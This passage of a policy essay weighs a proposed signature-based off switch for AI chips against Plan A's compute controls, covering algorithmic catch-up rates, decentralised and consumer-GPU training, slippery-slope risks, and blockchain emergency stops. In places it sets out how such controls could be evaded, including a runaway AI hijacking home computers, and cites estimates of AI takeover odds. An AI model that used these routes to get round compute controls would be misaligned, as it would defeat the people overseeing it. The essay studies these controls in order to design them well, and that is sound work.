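These rates are assumptions, but each has some support. CNAS's forecast works out to a factor of about 4 a year, including the effect of cheaper chips. If chip prices fall by 30 percent a year, as Alexander says, better algorithms account for a factor of about 2.8 a year, close to the slowest rate in the table.

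The middle rate is close to what Buterin's post of November 2026 implies. In the post, which Frances reported, he expects two extra years of better algorithms, at most, to make up for two years of construction. According to Epoch AI, the compute used in the largest training runs has recently grown about fivefold a year, or 25-fold in two years. If construction kept to that pace, algorithms would have to improve about fivefold a year to make up for it in two years, and faster to do so in less time.

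The fastest rate is more speculative. It is slower than the 40-fold yearly fall in the price of AI output, but competition and cheaper hardware also contributed to that fall, and training may not follow the same trend.

At the slowest rate, even a 90 percent cut would hold AI back throughout a two-year pause. At the middle rate, it would last through a one-year pause but not a two-year one, and at the fastest it would stop working after about ten months. A 99 percent cut would last more than two years at every rate except the fastest.

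The formula assumes that every developer loses the same share of compute, which is unlikely. Who holds the remaining compute matters at least as much as whether it is 1 percent or 10. Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, and the largest data centre held less than 2 percent of them. A tenth of the total would fill five such data centres. If a country outside the scheme held most of that tenth, its developers might have no lost compute to make up for, because they could still carry out training runs as large as any before the pause. If the remaining compute was mostly in phones and laptops, nobody could easily use much of it to train one model.

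### Would research slow down too?

Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a pause. Researchers find better ones partly by trying ideas in real training runs, and they would have much less hardware for this. An idea that helps a small model may not help a large one, so small experiments can't fully replace big ones. Epoch AI makes this point about methods for training over the internet. Developers haven't yet tested many of the promising ones at scale or in combination, and some will probably fail.

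If the same progress took twice as long, all the times in the table would double. A 90 percent cut would then last about 1.7 years even at the fastest rate.

Plan A's designers may expect a slowdown of this kind. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that they calculate a secret project with 1.5 percent of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If algorithms improved threefold each year, the project would make up its 67-fold shortage of compute in under four years. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since a decisive advantage requires more than matching what everyone could do before. Still, the gap is large, and slower research would help explain it.

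However, scarce hardware also gives researchers a stronger reason to look for efficient algorithms, and the switch doesn't stop them from thinking or publishing. Hamamoto (2026) explains in *What Is AI 2040?* that Plan A would steer developers towards bigger training runs and away from algorithmic breakthroughs, because governments can't recall a leaked algorithm the way they can switch off a data centre. A pause would give researchers the opposite incentive. Plan A's aim of avoiding such breakthroughs is in tension with its proposal to make nearly all AI research public, including any breakthrough that helped people with little hardware.

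### Training on scattered machines

Chips that train one model together have to exchange data constantly, so developers put them in the same building. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek v3 over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years with the simplest method. Newer methods let each machine train its own copy of the model for a while before the machines combine their results. In one experiment, the machines took up to 500 training steps between exchanges, which cut communication 500-fold with only a small loss of quality.

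Alexander is not worried about such methods. He writes that the largest successful decentralised run reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a leading model, and even that run used proper AI chips at several sites. He also cites an estimate from Plan A that training one leading model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. He says the Chinese government might conceivably enlist that many, but not secretly.

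Epoch AI's analysis supports the first figure. It found that the largest models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than leading models such as Grok 4. But the compute used in these internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, four times as fast as for leading models. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks training a leading model this way is technically feasible, but doubts that decentralised developers will gather enough compute this decade.

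A pause would stop the leading runs from growing, but it would also stop AI chips wherever they were, and much of the growth in scattered training came from those chips. Scattered training would therefore be unlikely to keep growing 20-fold a year, the rate at which it would close a 1,000-fold gap in 2.3 years.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) modelled training on scattered clusters and found that clusters too small to need registering could together exceed proposed training limits, at extra cost. It recommended wider registration rules. The finding is a serious problem for a registry that ignores small clusters, but not for a switch inside the chips.

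Epoch AI distinguishes one company linking its own giant data centres from thousands of small sites or individuals pooling spare machines. The term "decentralised" can refer to either, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) recommends that policymakers clearly distinguish "decentralised" from "distributed" training. The switch would stop the company's network, but it would stop a volunteer network only if the volunteers used covered chips.

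At its peak, Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on volunteers' own computers, was more powerful than the world's 500 largest supercomputers combined. Epoch AI calculates that 100 days at that rate would supply as much compute as was used to train GPT-4. But training is less efficient when it is spread across many machines. A rough extrapolation by Epoch AI suggests that training across 10,000 sites would take six times as much compute as training in one place. The extra compute would add about 1.6 years to the catch-up times at the slowest rate in the table, one year at the middle rate and eight months at the fastest.

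But a company or government could fill a data centre with consumer hardware, such as gaming graphics cards. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* estimated that data-centre processors would train large models only about three times as fast as consumer ones in 2025, and about five times as fast in 2035. It also estimated that a Chinese stockpile of consumer cards could quickly reproduce GPT-4. Buterin's switch wouldn't cover such a data centre if "industrial-scale hardware" meant only certain types of chip. Governments could cover it by regulating large collections of consumer cards. This would still leave individual owners alone, but governments would need inspectors or power records to find the buildings.

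Alexander's point about secrecy is also weaker during a pause than under Plan A. A state that never joined the scheme could enlist its citizens' computers openly, and a runaway AI able to hack those computers could use them without anyone's permission.

### Plan A's answer if consumer hardware grows

Plan A would fall back on cap-and-trade or redesigned chips only once consumer hardware production looked likely to double. According to Astral Codex Ten, production would double in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, or earlier if AI caused an economic boom.

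Under cap-and-trade, governments would cap the number of chips that can train AI, and manufacturers would need permits, which they could buy from one another. Buyers wouldn't need a licence, but would pay more. Manufacturers could sell as many redesigned chips as they liked. Alexander expects the extra cost to last only briefly, since companies would have a strong reason to switch to the new designs.

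The weakness of this plan is that it measures device production, which grows more slowly than algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, under eight months of progress has the same effect as doubling the number of devices. A model that takes 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers to train today would take about 1 percent or less after two years, even if factories made no extra devices. Governments that waited for production to double could therefore act years too late. Plan A partly addresses this by steering research away from algorithmic breakthroughs, but Buterin's switch includes no such policy.

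Redesigning chips to block AI training may not work either. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast some of its gaming cards could mine Ethereum's cryptocurrency, to stop miners from buying up the supply. Within weeks it accidentally released software that removed the limit from one model, and by 2022 miners could bypass it on the others. A limit on AI training might be better designed, but it would have to allow games, video editing and running AI models, which use much of the same arithmetic as training.

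Even a redesign that worked would put into laptops the kind of control that Buterin's exemption was meant to keep out.

### Keep it narrow, or keep it working?

The switch can hold back a dangerous AI only while that AI needs more compute than the exempt hardware can supply. Better algorithms reduce the compute it needs, and faster consumer chips increase the compute available. If governments don't change the exemption, the switch will eventually fail to hold back dangerous AI, even though it can still shut down data centres. To keep it effective, they have to cover more hardware or restrict the spread of better algorithms. A decentralist has good reason to oppose both, because covering more hardware requires controls on personal devices and restricting algorithms requires some form of censorship.

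Governments must either define "industrial-scale" by a fixed level of performance or raise that level as technology improves. If they keep it fixed, ordinary computers will gradually pass it and come under the switch without anyone voting to include them. Fixed limits on AI models are already starting to cover more models. Epoch AI estimates that one notable model had passed 10²⁶ operations of training compute by February 2025, and projects about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. If governments raise the level, consumer devices stay exempt, but so does increasingly capable hardware.

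Plan A's supporters face the same difficulty. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that once people can train a dangerous AI on university-grade hardware, governments can no longer make a deal that doesn't depend on trust, because anyone could be hiding a few supercomputers. He thinks cheap measures could delay that point, but preventing it altogether "could require authoritarian-seeming interventions" or slower economic growth. The plan therefore aims to finish its work within a decade or two.

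Buterin gives a similar answer on a shorter schedule, since his switch only has to provide a year or two of delay. This avoids much of the problem because the delay would start when a dangerous new ability appears. That will probably happen first in the largest data centres, where developers train their best models, and laptops will be furthest from having the ability at that point. Even if a laptop could match the supercomputers of 2027 by 2032, that would matter little if the danger first appeared in 2032 and needed that year's supercomputers.

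So the exemption could last for many years and still leave the switch useful against each new danger. But the signers would have to act soon after the danger appeared, and the switch would work only once against it. If they paused AI in 2032 and the world failed to prepare, a second pause in 2037 would do little about an ability that had spread to home computers by then.

### Would one or two years be enough?

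The value of the delay depends on what people build during it. Two years of urgent work could fix a lot of software, but probably couldn't put good air filters in most of the world's buildings. Buterin counts current AI among the best tools for building defences, and a pause would take most of it away. Work done before a pause would therefore be especially valuable. In a comment that Zvi reprints, Buterin argues that defensive technologies are worth building whether or not superintelligence is near. Zvi agrees they are worth building, but doubts they would be enough against a superintelligence.

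Estimates by Eli Lifland, who co-wrote Plan A, suggest that extra time matters less than how people use it. In the figures Hamamoto reports, Lifland expects that if companies race, AI will take about a year to get from automating programming to being able to take over, with a 25 percent chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI. If the leading company spends part of its lead on safety, the period is hardly longer, at 1.1 years, but the chance rises to 40 percent. If the US sabotages Chinese AI projects to widen its lead and spends that lead on safety, the period grows to two or three years, but the chance rises only to 50 percent. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, and sabotage carries risks that a pause does not. But his figures fit Buterin's claim that a year in "wartime mode" is worth far more than an ordinary year. They also suggest that a pause would achieve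 little if people spent it waiting for the chips to be switched back on.

When the chips came back on, they would run better algorithms. If algorithms had become 3 times as efficient each year, the same hardware would be 9 times as effective after a two-year pause. At 6 times a year, it would be 36 times as effective. Zvi mentions two critics of Plan A, Tom Davidson and Curt Tigges, who worry about this kind of "compute overhang". Buterin's signatures would make the jump more abrupt, because the signers can't restart a few data centres first. They could soften it by signing one week in four, then one week in two, but businesses that need AI every day would find this almost as bad as a full pause.

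Manufacturers could also build the time limit into the hardware, so that each chip stops requiring signatures ten years after it leaves the factory. The chip's clock would have to resist tampering, because an owner might try to set it forward to escape the switch early. The switch would then disappear unless governments chose to put the component into each new generation of chips, and they would have to defend that choice each time.

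## Would a narrow control lead to wider ones?

A decentralist could be content with a switch that covers only data centres and still vote against it, for fear of what other people will do with it later. Critics usually say that the switch "sets a precedent". That can mean several things, and evidence could count against each of them:

- Officials will find new uses for the records or the hardware, because reusing them costs little.
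- When people evade the control, governments will add harsher rules.
- Powers that governments take in an emergency will outlast it.
- Anyone who can turn something off will eventually do so for bad reasons.

### How one step makes the next one cheaper

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) uses "slippery slope" to mean any case in which decision A, which someone might like, makes it materially more likely that others will bring about decision B, which that person opposes. Being able to draw a sensible line between A and B doesn't answer the worry, because other voters may prefer to draw it somewhere else.

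He illustrates this with street cameras. Suppose 20 percent of voters want no cameras, 20 percent want cameras whose tapes the police soon erase, and 60 percent want cameras with permanent archives and face recognition. Suppose also that 30 percent of the people who like either kind of camera think the equipment costs too much.

| What voters want | Share of voters | Would vote to install plain cameras | Would vote to add face recognition once cameras are up |
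|---|---|---|---|
| No cameras | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain cameras only | 20% | 14% | 0% |
| Cameras with face recognition | 60% | 42% | 60% |
| Total | 100% | 56% | 60% |

A proposal for cameras with face recognition would get only 42 percent of the vote at the start. A proposal for plain cameras passes, and once the city has paid for them, the objection about cost disappears and face recognition passes too, even though nobody has changed their mind about privacy. By voting for plain cameras, the 14 percent who wanted only those helped bring about the result they most wanted to avoid.

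Gun registration could lead to confiscation in the same way. Without a list of gun owners, the police would have to search every home, which would be expensive, unpopular and, in the United States, unconstitutional. A list would let them find the guns more easily and might give them legal grounds to search the homes on it. Volokh notes that confiscation followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, but he grants that nobody can be sure registration helped cause it. Of the six ways he lists in which registration might lead to confiscation, he finds only two fairly plausible, those in which it makes confiscation practically or legally easier.

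Evasion can have a similar effect. Some people who oppose a mild ban on marijuana would rather see the police enforce it severely than see people ignore it. In Volokh's example, these people are 20 percent of voters, and their votes are enough to pass severe enforcement, which would have failed if it had been proposed first.

### The registry and the signatures

Volokh suggests asking what information, tools, experience and legal powers a first step would give a government, and what each would make easier. The answers are very different for a chip registry than for a signed-hardware scheme.

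Officials could use a registry's list of owners to tax those owners, requisition chips in a war, send inspectors to a company the officials dislike or order one data centre to close. None of this needs new hardware, and a short amendment could authorise most of it. If the list came to include hobbyists with old server chips, it might help the police justify searching their homes.

The weekly signatures give officials no such list. To use the component against one company, they would have to change what it accepts, for example by requiring a separate signature for each chip. A less obvious method would be to keep the same message but put different public keys into different batches of chips. If chips sold in one country had different keys from all other chips, someone could stop that country's chips alone. Outsiders could detect this by testing whether the same published signatures work on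 chips bought in many places.

The registry is therefore the easier of the two to reuse. A government that wanted the switch but feared such reuse could probably do without a general registry of owners if it accepted a 90 percent cut in compute.

A narrow control can lead to wider ones through its justification as well as its tools. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, another law-review article on slippery slopes, starts from the observation that legal decisions usually need justifications. The justification for the switch is that a dangerous AI must not get the hardware it needs, and this applies to laptops too once such an AI can run on them. Buterin's reasons for exempting laptops are separate, so they have to be strong enough to outweigh the original justification when it supports controlling laptops.

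### Would a weekly signature annoy anyone?

One of those reasons is what Buterin calls the "inherent annoyingness" of going online every week for a signature. This seems wrong for most phones and computers, which are online all day and already download signed updates overnight. A weekly permission would be a far smaller download.

Many office computers already do something very close to it. Under one of Microsoft's licensing systems for large organisations, each copy of Windows tries to renew its activation every seven days and must succeed at least once every 180. Most employees have never heard of this system. If renewal fails, though, Windows only shows warnings and keeps working.

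However, people did resist a harsher rule. In June 2013 Microsoft announced that its Xbox One console would have to connect to the internet once every 24 hours to play games. Furious complaints led it to withdraw the requirement within two weeks. Some customers had poor connections, but many objected to the company having a say over games they had paid for. They also knew about the rule before they bought the console, whereas a component that sat unused in a laptop for ten years might attract much less attention.

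So the routine would not protect consumer devices, although the prospect of losing them might. A pause that covered laptops and phones would stop hospitals, shops and emergency calls for a year or more, which no government could easily defend. If the signatures stayed device-independent, the switch would remain all-or-nothing, and nobody could use it to disable one dissident's laptop. Governments would therefore gain very little by extending it to consumer devices unless they also gave up the all-or-nothing property. This makes that property a better safeguard for laptops than inconvenience is.

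The switch would also add less than it might seem to the technical means of controlling laptops, because most new phones and computers already contain a security chip that can check signatures. Volokh's mechanism only works if the first step removes a real obstacle, and the main obstacles to a kill switch in laptops are now political. International signers and a working treaty might still weaken those political obstacles, because governments would already have the institutions and some experience of running them.

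### Registers and emergencies that lasted

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government grows by a ratchet. In the world wars and the Depression, the US government took new powers quickly. It gave up many of them afterwards but stayed larger than it would have been without the crisis, because agencies, legal precedents and a public used to intervention remained. His argument applies mainly to the controls governments would add during a pause, such as searches for smuggled chips or limits on gaming cards, because the component itself would already be in place.

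Research on function creep focuses more on how quietly a system's uses change. Bert-Jaap Koops, a Dutch legal scholar, argued in 2021 that a new use alone should not count as function creep. In his account, function creep changes a system's proper purpose too gradually for people to notice, so they never have the debate they should have had.

Britain's wartime register spread beyond its original purposes and was later only partly withdrawn. In 1939 the government recorded more than 40 million people and gave them identity cards, for conscription, security and rationing. By 1950, 39 government agencies were using the records. That December a policeman stopped a motorist named Clarence Willcock, who refused to show his card. Willcock lost in court, but the Lord Chief Justice criticised the police for routinely demanding cards under a law passed for other purposes. The government abolished the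 cards in 1952, but the National Health Service went on using the register.

The United States has a register that stayed much narrower. Since 1934, owners have had to register machine guns, silencers and a few other weapons with the federal government. The requirement has never covered ordinary rifles and pistols, and in 1986 Congress prohibited a federal registry of them. But the same law banned civilians from buying newly made machine guns, so the rules became much stricter even though the register hardly widened. A chip registry could develop in the same way, never covering laptops but ending in a ban on keeping data-centre chips at home.

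Volokh would probably see the 1986 prohibition as useful to both sides. He argues that a firm legal barrier to B can make A easier to pass, because people who fear B no longer have to oppose A. An ordinary law is a weaker barrier than the constitutional rights he has in mind, since a later Congress can repeal it. For the off switch, a treaty could forbid signatures in consumer devices and the use of inspection records for tax or policing. Several governments would then have to agree to lift the ban, although a single government could still break it.

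The two registers are useful to compare because they turned out differently, but one case of each outcome can't show which is more common. Historians also write more about registers that spread than about those that didn't. A fair estimate would need a list of registers drawn up before anyone knew what became of them.

### Governments with a switch, and a body that refused to use one

Internet shutdowns are the best-documented case of governments turning off other people's technology. *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025*, by Access Now, a digital-rights group that campaigns against shutdowns, counted 313 in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Conflict was the most common trigger, accounting for 125 shutdowns. Myanmar had 95 and India had 65. *India, Asia-Pacific and the Surge of Internet Shutdowns in 2025*, published by The Wire, reports that shutdowns affected only 28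 countries in 2016 and that the newcomers in 2025 included Lithuania and the United States.

Other researchers get much lower numbers. The Internet Society's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025* recorded 916 shutdowns in seven years, while Access Now's figures for the last three years alone total 906. The Internet Society found that 70.8 percent of shutdowns lasted a day or less. But Access Now found that 75 from 2025 were still in effect at the start of 2026, compared with 54 a year earlier.

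Russia is the clearest example of a government stretching its justification for internet shutdowns. Emerging information suggests that the authorities imposed hundreds or thousands of disruptions in 2025, mostly as a defence against drones, but Access Now reports that many were in places with no drone attacks. Its total includes only 20 Russian shutdowns because it is still verifying the rest.

These figures make it hard to believe that governments will leave a convenient switch alone. However, they don't count shutdowns that governments considered and rejected. Most shutdowns are also selective. A ministry can cut off a rebellious province and keep its own offices online, while Buterin's signers would have to stop everyone's chips. The figures are therefore stronger evidence against a registry backed by shutdown orders, which a government could use against one owner.

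In the best-known case on the other side, a central body refused to act. That body was ICANN, which coordinates the internet's system of names. On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's national domains, such as .ru, to arrange the revocation of security certificates for sites that used them, and to shut down the root servers in Russia, which help computers find addresses (Digital Watch, *ICANN responds to Ukraine’s request to cut Russia off*).

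Marby (2022), ICANN's chief executive, expressed sympathy on 2 March but refused Ukraine's request to revoke Russia's top-level domains, writing that ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority" and worked to keep the internet from being politicised. Tech Newsday's *ICANN Reject Ukraine’s Plea To Revoke Russia’s Top Level Domains* (2022) reports that Andrew Sullivan, who led the Internet Society, called cutting Russia off "a slippery slope". Fear of setting a precedent can therefore help keep a control narrow.

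ICANN refused Ukraine's request at a time when sympathy for Ukraine made refusing especially hard. But it also lacked the power to do what Ukraine wanted. In its *Reply to the Deputy Prime Minister, Minister of Digital Transformation of Ukraine*, a message to its own community, ICANN explained that no single actor can control the internet or shut it down, and that it can't act alone against a country's domain. Signers who could stop chips by withholding their signatures would find such a request harder to refuse. The case is therefore better evidence for limiting what a central body can do than for trusting it to show restraint.

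### The chip rules of January 2026

In his defence of Plan A in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander lists five demanding controls on AI chips, including bank-style customer checks, and says the Trump administration had "quietly enacted all of them" that January. He had not seen any of the plan's critics object. He thinks the rules go a substantial part of the way to Plan A's.

The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), is narrower than his list suggests. It applies to companies that want to export certain chips, up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, to China or Macau. The bureau had previously presumed that it would refuse such exports. It now considers each application, if the exporter meets conditions that include the following:

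- The exporter describes how the buyer checks its customers and physically protects the chips.
- It lists remote users of the chips who are in, or belong to companies from, China, Russia and six other places.
- It verifies that cloud providers will not pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without the bureau's permission.
- An independent American laboratory reviews every shipment, though it may test a sample and not every chip.
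- Exports to China and Macau stay at or below half of what American customers have received of the same product.

The rule loosened a near-ban, and it imposes none of these duties on a company that buys chips in Texas to use there. Plan A's registry and inspections would cover that company too. So the rule is a precedent for checking customers and testing hardware at the border, but not for registering American owners or disabling their chips.

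The United States first restricted AI chips for China in October 2022. Nvidia then designed versions that fell just below the limits, and a year later the government widened its definition of a restricted chip, which brought in the RTX 4090, a gaming card. One reader of Astral Codex Ten predicts the same cycle for Plan A, and expects it to end with rules that apply to "basically everything Turing-complete", meaning nearly every computer. The chip controls did go through that cycle, but they never reached nearly every computer, since the government relaxed its policy in 2026 while most consumer hardware was still outside the controls.

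The definition did acquire a second purpose. JD Supra reports that in December 2025 President Trump agreed to allow the sales in return for a 25 percent fee to the government. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) adds that the government raised tariffs on chips at the same time, using the same performance thresholds. Officials had set those thresholds to protect national security, so using them to raise money as well is a fairly open form of function creep. It also gives the government a financial reason to permit exports.

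The rule also lends some support to Higgs. The Bureau of Industry and Security cites the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as its main authority, but it still lists an executive order from August 2001 among its legal bases. President George W. Bush used that order to declare a national emergency when an export law expired, and his successors kept renewing the emergency, even after Congress passed a replacement law. Because the emergency preserved existing controls, it shows that such a declaration can last for years but doesn't show that its scope grows.

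Alexander takes the silence over the January rules as a sign that critics of Plan A are exaggerating. But if people who follow AI closely missed those rules, public alarm is not a dependable safeguard against the next ones. The bureau issued the January rules as final without first asking for public comment, and it could tighten the conditions the same way.

### The ban on new open-weight models

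An off switch doesn't need Plan A's ban on training new open-weight models, because the component checks whether a chip may run and doesn't track what happens to the model afterwards. Plan A includes both because it is also meant to stop dangerous abilities from spreading irreversibly.

Alexander gives two reasons in Astral Codex Ten why little might be lost under the ban. Leading open-weight models already cost more than $100 million to train, and companies may not give their models away if training costs reach $10 billion. Governments may restrict open-weight models anyway, since nobody can add safeguards to a model that people have already downloaded.

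The loss would be considerable at present. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* cites an analyst's report that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, but they clearly value having the choice.

Plan A would require companies to publish their research instead of their model weights, so that anyone with as much compute could build a comparable AI. Its designers predict that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute. That spread would prevent any one government from censoring all AI, but it would not give people the privacy of running a model at home.

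Alexander worries that a less idealistic government could pass the ban without the duty to publish. This is a serious risk, because large AI companies would have good reason to lobby for a law that removes competitors without requiring the publication of research that would create new ones. A legislature could reduce the risk by delaying the ban until companies had published their research.

Buterin's switch does not ban open-weight models, but evasion could create demand for a ban. During a pause, people could still run models they had already downloaded on exempt computers. If one of those models were the danger, the signers could not stop it by shutting down data centres, and officials would want to restrict open models before the next emergency. They could not recall copies already in circulation, so they would have to restrict a dangerous model before its release, when they would have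 the least evidence that it was dangerous.

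## How have decentralised systems used emergency stops of their own?

Blockchain communities, from which d/acc partly comes, have argued for a decade over whether a decentralised system may have an emergency stop, and many of them have built and used one. Their record shows how people who distrust central control have used it themselves.

A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers copy and check by the same rules. A smart contract is a program on that ledger that holds money and pays it out as its code directs. Developers often put a contract under multi-signature control, so that a set number of keyholders, say nine of twelve, must sign before anything changes. *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (2022) describes a way to freeze a whole platform by giving every contract an "emergency stop" function that its developer, the project team or a regulator could use. Buterin's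 plan to put a component in every AI chip is similar.

### The DAO

The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum, launched in April 2016 and soon held nearly $200 million. Sirer (2026), in *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again*, compares a flaw in its code to that of a cash machine that pays out before it updates the customer's balance. In June a thief used the flaw to withdraw the same money repeatedly, taking about $60 million in ether, Ethereum's currency. That was 5 percent of all ether, and another 10 percent was at risk.

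The thief could not spend the stolen money yet. In *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*, Buterin (2016) told users that the contract would hold it for about 27 days, and described a proposed software change that would keep it frozen for longer without reversing any transaction. A week later, in *DAO Wars*, Szilágyi (2016) asked the miners, whose computers added new entries to the ledger, to vote on the freeze. Miners who ignored the update counted as voting against it. Szilágyi presented the freeze as a temporary measure to give people time to find a better solution, much as Buterin now presents the soft pause. Szilágyi admitted that it would also lock up innocent users' funds of the same type until a later update released them.

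The developers had to drop the freeze because of a security flaw, according to the AI Incident Database. BitMEX's *Revisiting “The DAO”* recounts that friendly hackers had meanwhile used the thief's method to move about 8.1 million ether to safety. The thief still held about 3.6 million. The remaining option was a hard fork, a more drastic step in which developers release software whose rules allow something that the old rules forbid. Computers that don't adopt the new software end up on a separate chain.

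Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, wrote that neither the Ethereum Foundation nor any other single body could decide whether to fork, so a vote weighted by ether holdings would set the default in Geth, one of the main Ethereum programs. On 20 July the fork moved about 12 million ether into a contract from which The DAO's investors could withdraw it. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that roughly 85 percent of miners adopted the fork. Anyone who disagreed could start the software with an option that kept the old rules, and enough people did so to keep the original chain running as Ethereum Classic.

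Supporters of the fork argued that a thief with so much ether could destabilise the whole system, and that the victims could get their money back. Buterin was on this side. Opponents thought the fork was worse than the theft. In a declaration of independence, the Ethereum Classic community accused the Foundation of rushing the decision and relying on an unrepresentative vote. The declaration's principle is "code is law", and its ideal is a "world computer that cannot be shut down". On that view, a stop is wrong even if everyone agrees about the emergency, because people use the system so that nobody's judgement can override it. Fortune (2016) reported a more practical complaint, that influential people lobbying for the fork had invested in The DAO. A signer that owned shares in AI companies would have a similar conflict of interest.

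Ethereum Classic is now worth far less than 1 percent as much as Ethereum, according to Sirer. Most users evidently accepted the intervention, though many may have just followed the developers and the default settings. In any case, d/acc's founder had backed an exceptional override of a decentralised system nine years before he proposed another.

### Ten years of emergency powers

Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, classify emergency powers by how much they can stop and who can use them. A power may stop a whole network, one asset, one application, one feature of an application, or particular accounts. It may belong to a set of keyholders, a delegated council with a mandate and duties to report, or everyone, through a vote or some other broad process.

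Buterin's switch has the widest scope on this scale. If the three signers held only keys, they would be a keyholder set, the most concentrated kind of authority. A treaty that gave them a mandate, reporting duties and a term of office would make them a council, without any change to the chips.

Elem and Talmon collected 705 thefts and failures from 2016 to 2026. An emergency power could in theory have helped in 601 of them, which had losses of about $9.6 billion, and somebody used such a power in 130 of those cases. Fewer than 50 incidents accounted for about 80 percent of the losses. Elem and Talmon fit a power law to these losses and cite a statistical test as confirmation, although a result like theirs (p below 0.001) normally means that the curve fits badly. Even without the curve, the losses are clearly concentrated in a few incidents, which supports Buterin's idea that an emergency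 stop is worth having because of rare disasters.

For 52 interventions they could verify the details. "Success" seems to mean the share of the threatened money that an intervention saved.

| Who acted | Cases | Typical time to contain the theft | Average success | Money protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyholders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% | $0.55 billion |
| Delegated council | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% | $0.88 billion |
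| Vote or other broad process | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% | $0.17 billion |

The last row doesn't mean that voters stop thefts best. In the Cetus theft of May 2025, thieves took $220 million on the Sui blockchain, and the operators of its computers froze $162 million before holders of 90.9 percent of the voting stake approved returning the money. The DAO fork also counts as a complete success, though the thief kept the coins on Ethereum Classic, which were worth around $7 million by September 2016, according to Fortune.

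Elem and Talmon conclude that councils are the "sweet spot", but nine cases are weak evidence for that. The 2021 Poly Network theft, after which the thief returned $611 million, could alone account for most of the councils' total. The finding about speed is more reliable, because a process that needs more people to agree would be expected to take longer.

Elem and Talmon found that interventions aimed at single accounts or features saved a median of 25.8 percent of the money, against 10.0 percent for those aimed at whole applications or networks, and took a median of 90 minutes instead of 114. The average shares saved were close, at 43.5 and 40.4 percent. They therefore recommend precise tools, with complete halts as a last resort. But a precise tool can single somebody out, which Buterin's signatures do not allow. The blockchain evidence suggests that this all-or-nothing property makes a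 stop less effective as well as more disruptive.

### What does an unused stop cost?

To weigh these effects, Elem and Talmon give a formula for the expected cost of an emergency power:

expected cost = *C* + Σ *p* × (*T* × *D* + *B*)

Here *C* is the ongoing burden that centralisation places on people even if nobody uses the power. For each type of emergency, *p* is its probability, *D* is the damage it does per hour, *T* is the time needed to contain it, and *B* is the disruption the intervention causes.

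*B* is a fixed amount however long the stop lasts. That may be reasonable for a blockchain that halts for an afternoon, but a soft pause lasts a year or two. Anyone who applied the formula to chips would have to multiply the weekly disruption by the number of weeks, which would make the formula far less likely to favour a pause.

Decentralists care most about *C*, but the study doesn't really measure it. Elem and Talmon calculate it by multiplying the system's market value by a discount for distrust and by one minus the community's average sentiment, on a scale from −1 to 1. A program that scores the tone of text rated 271 posts at +0.028 on average, which lowers *C* by less than 3 percent. Posts about emergency pauses in general averaged −0.128, and posts about recovering money averaged +0.236, so people seem to like what these powers achieve more than the powers themselves. But the formula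 assumes that sentiment changes the cost. Nobody compared the value of systems with and without a stop, and Elem and Talmon call *C* a thinking tool. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026), a specification for another blockchain, lists how an unused override affects trust as an open question.

Many users may not know that some blockchains can freeze funds. Elem and Talmon cite a scan of 166 blockchains, which found that 16 could already do this and another 19 could add the ability with small changes.

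### Arbitrum and THORChain

In April 2026 thieves took about $292 million from a project called Kelp DAO, and some of it passed through Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum. Arbitrum's twelve-member Security Council can change the network's core software immediately if nine members agree. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* reports that the council, with input from law enforcement, froze ether worth over $71 million.

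Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes how the council replaced a contract with a version that could send transactions in another user's name, used it to move the thief's ether to an address nobody could spend from, and then restored the original. Most members who replied on Arbitrum's forum were grateful. Several were also uneasy, because the council could impersonate any user in the same way and had published no rule about when it would do so. They asked for criteria for using the power, an end date for it, and a report after each use.

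The council left the release of the money to a vote, and in May 90.96 percent voted to give it to a recovery effort, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). By then a US court order had restricted the transfer. Investigators attributed the theft to North Korean hackers, and people with unpaid court judgments against North Korea claimed the ether, according to The Defiant's *Lawyer Attempts to Seize Frozen ETH Linked to Kelp Exploit*. By freezing the ether, the council had created a fund that outsiders could claim. 21shares' *Binance hack* reports that the council used its power again within about six months, moving 8,425 ether and 75 million of Arbitrum's own tokens to a frozen wallet after thieves took $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance on 29 October.

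THORChain, a service for swapping currencies between blockchains, by contrast refuses to block particular users. When the exchange Bitget lost more than $380 million and asked for help, THORChain replied that it was decentralised and open to all. Yet four months earlier, its operators had halted all trading after a theft of about $10 million from THORChain itself. Protos' *THORChain refuses to block Bitget funds, despite pausing after own hack* reports that many people thought this hypocritical, especially because the service took in almost $1.2 million in the two days after the Bitget theft.

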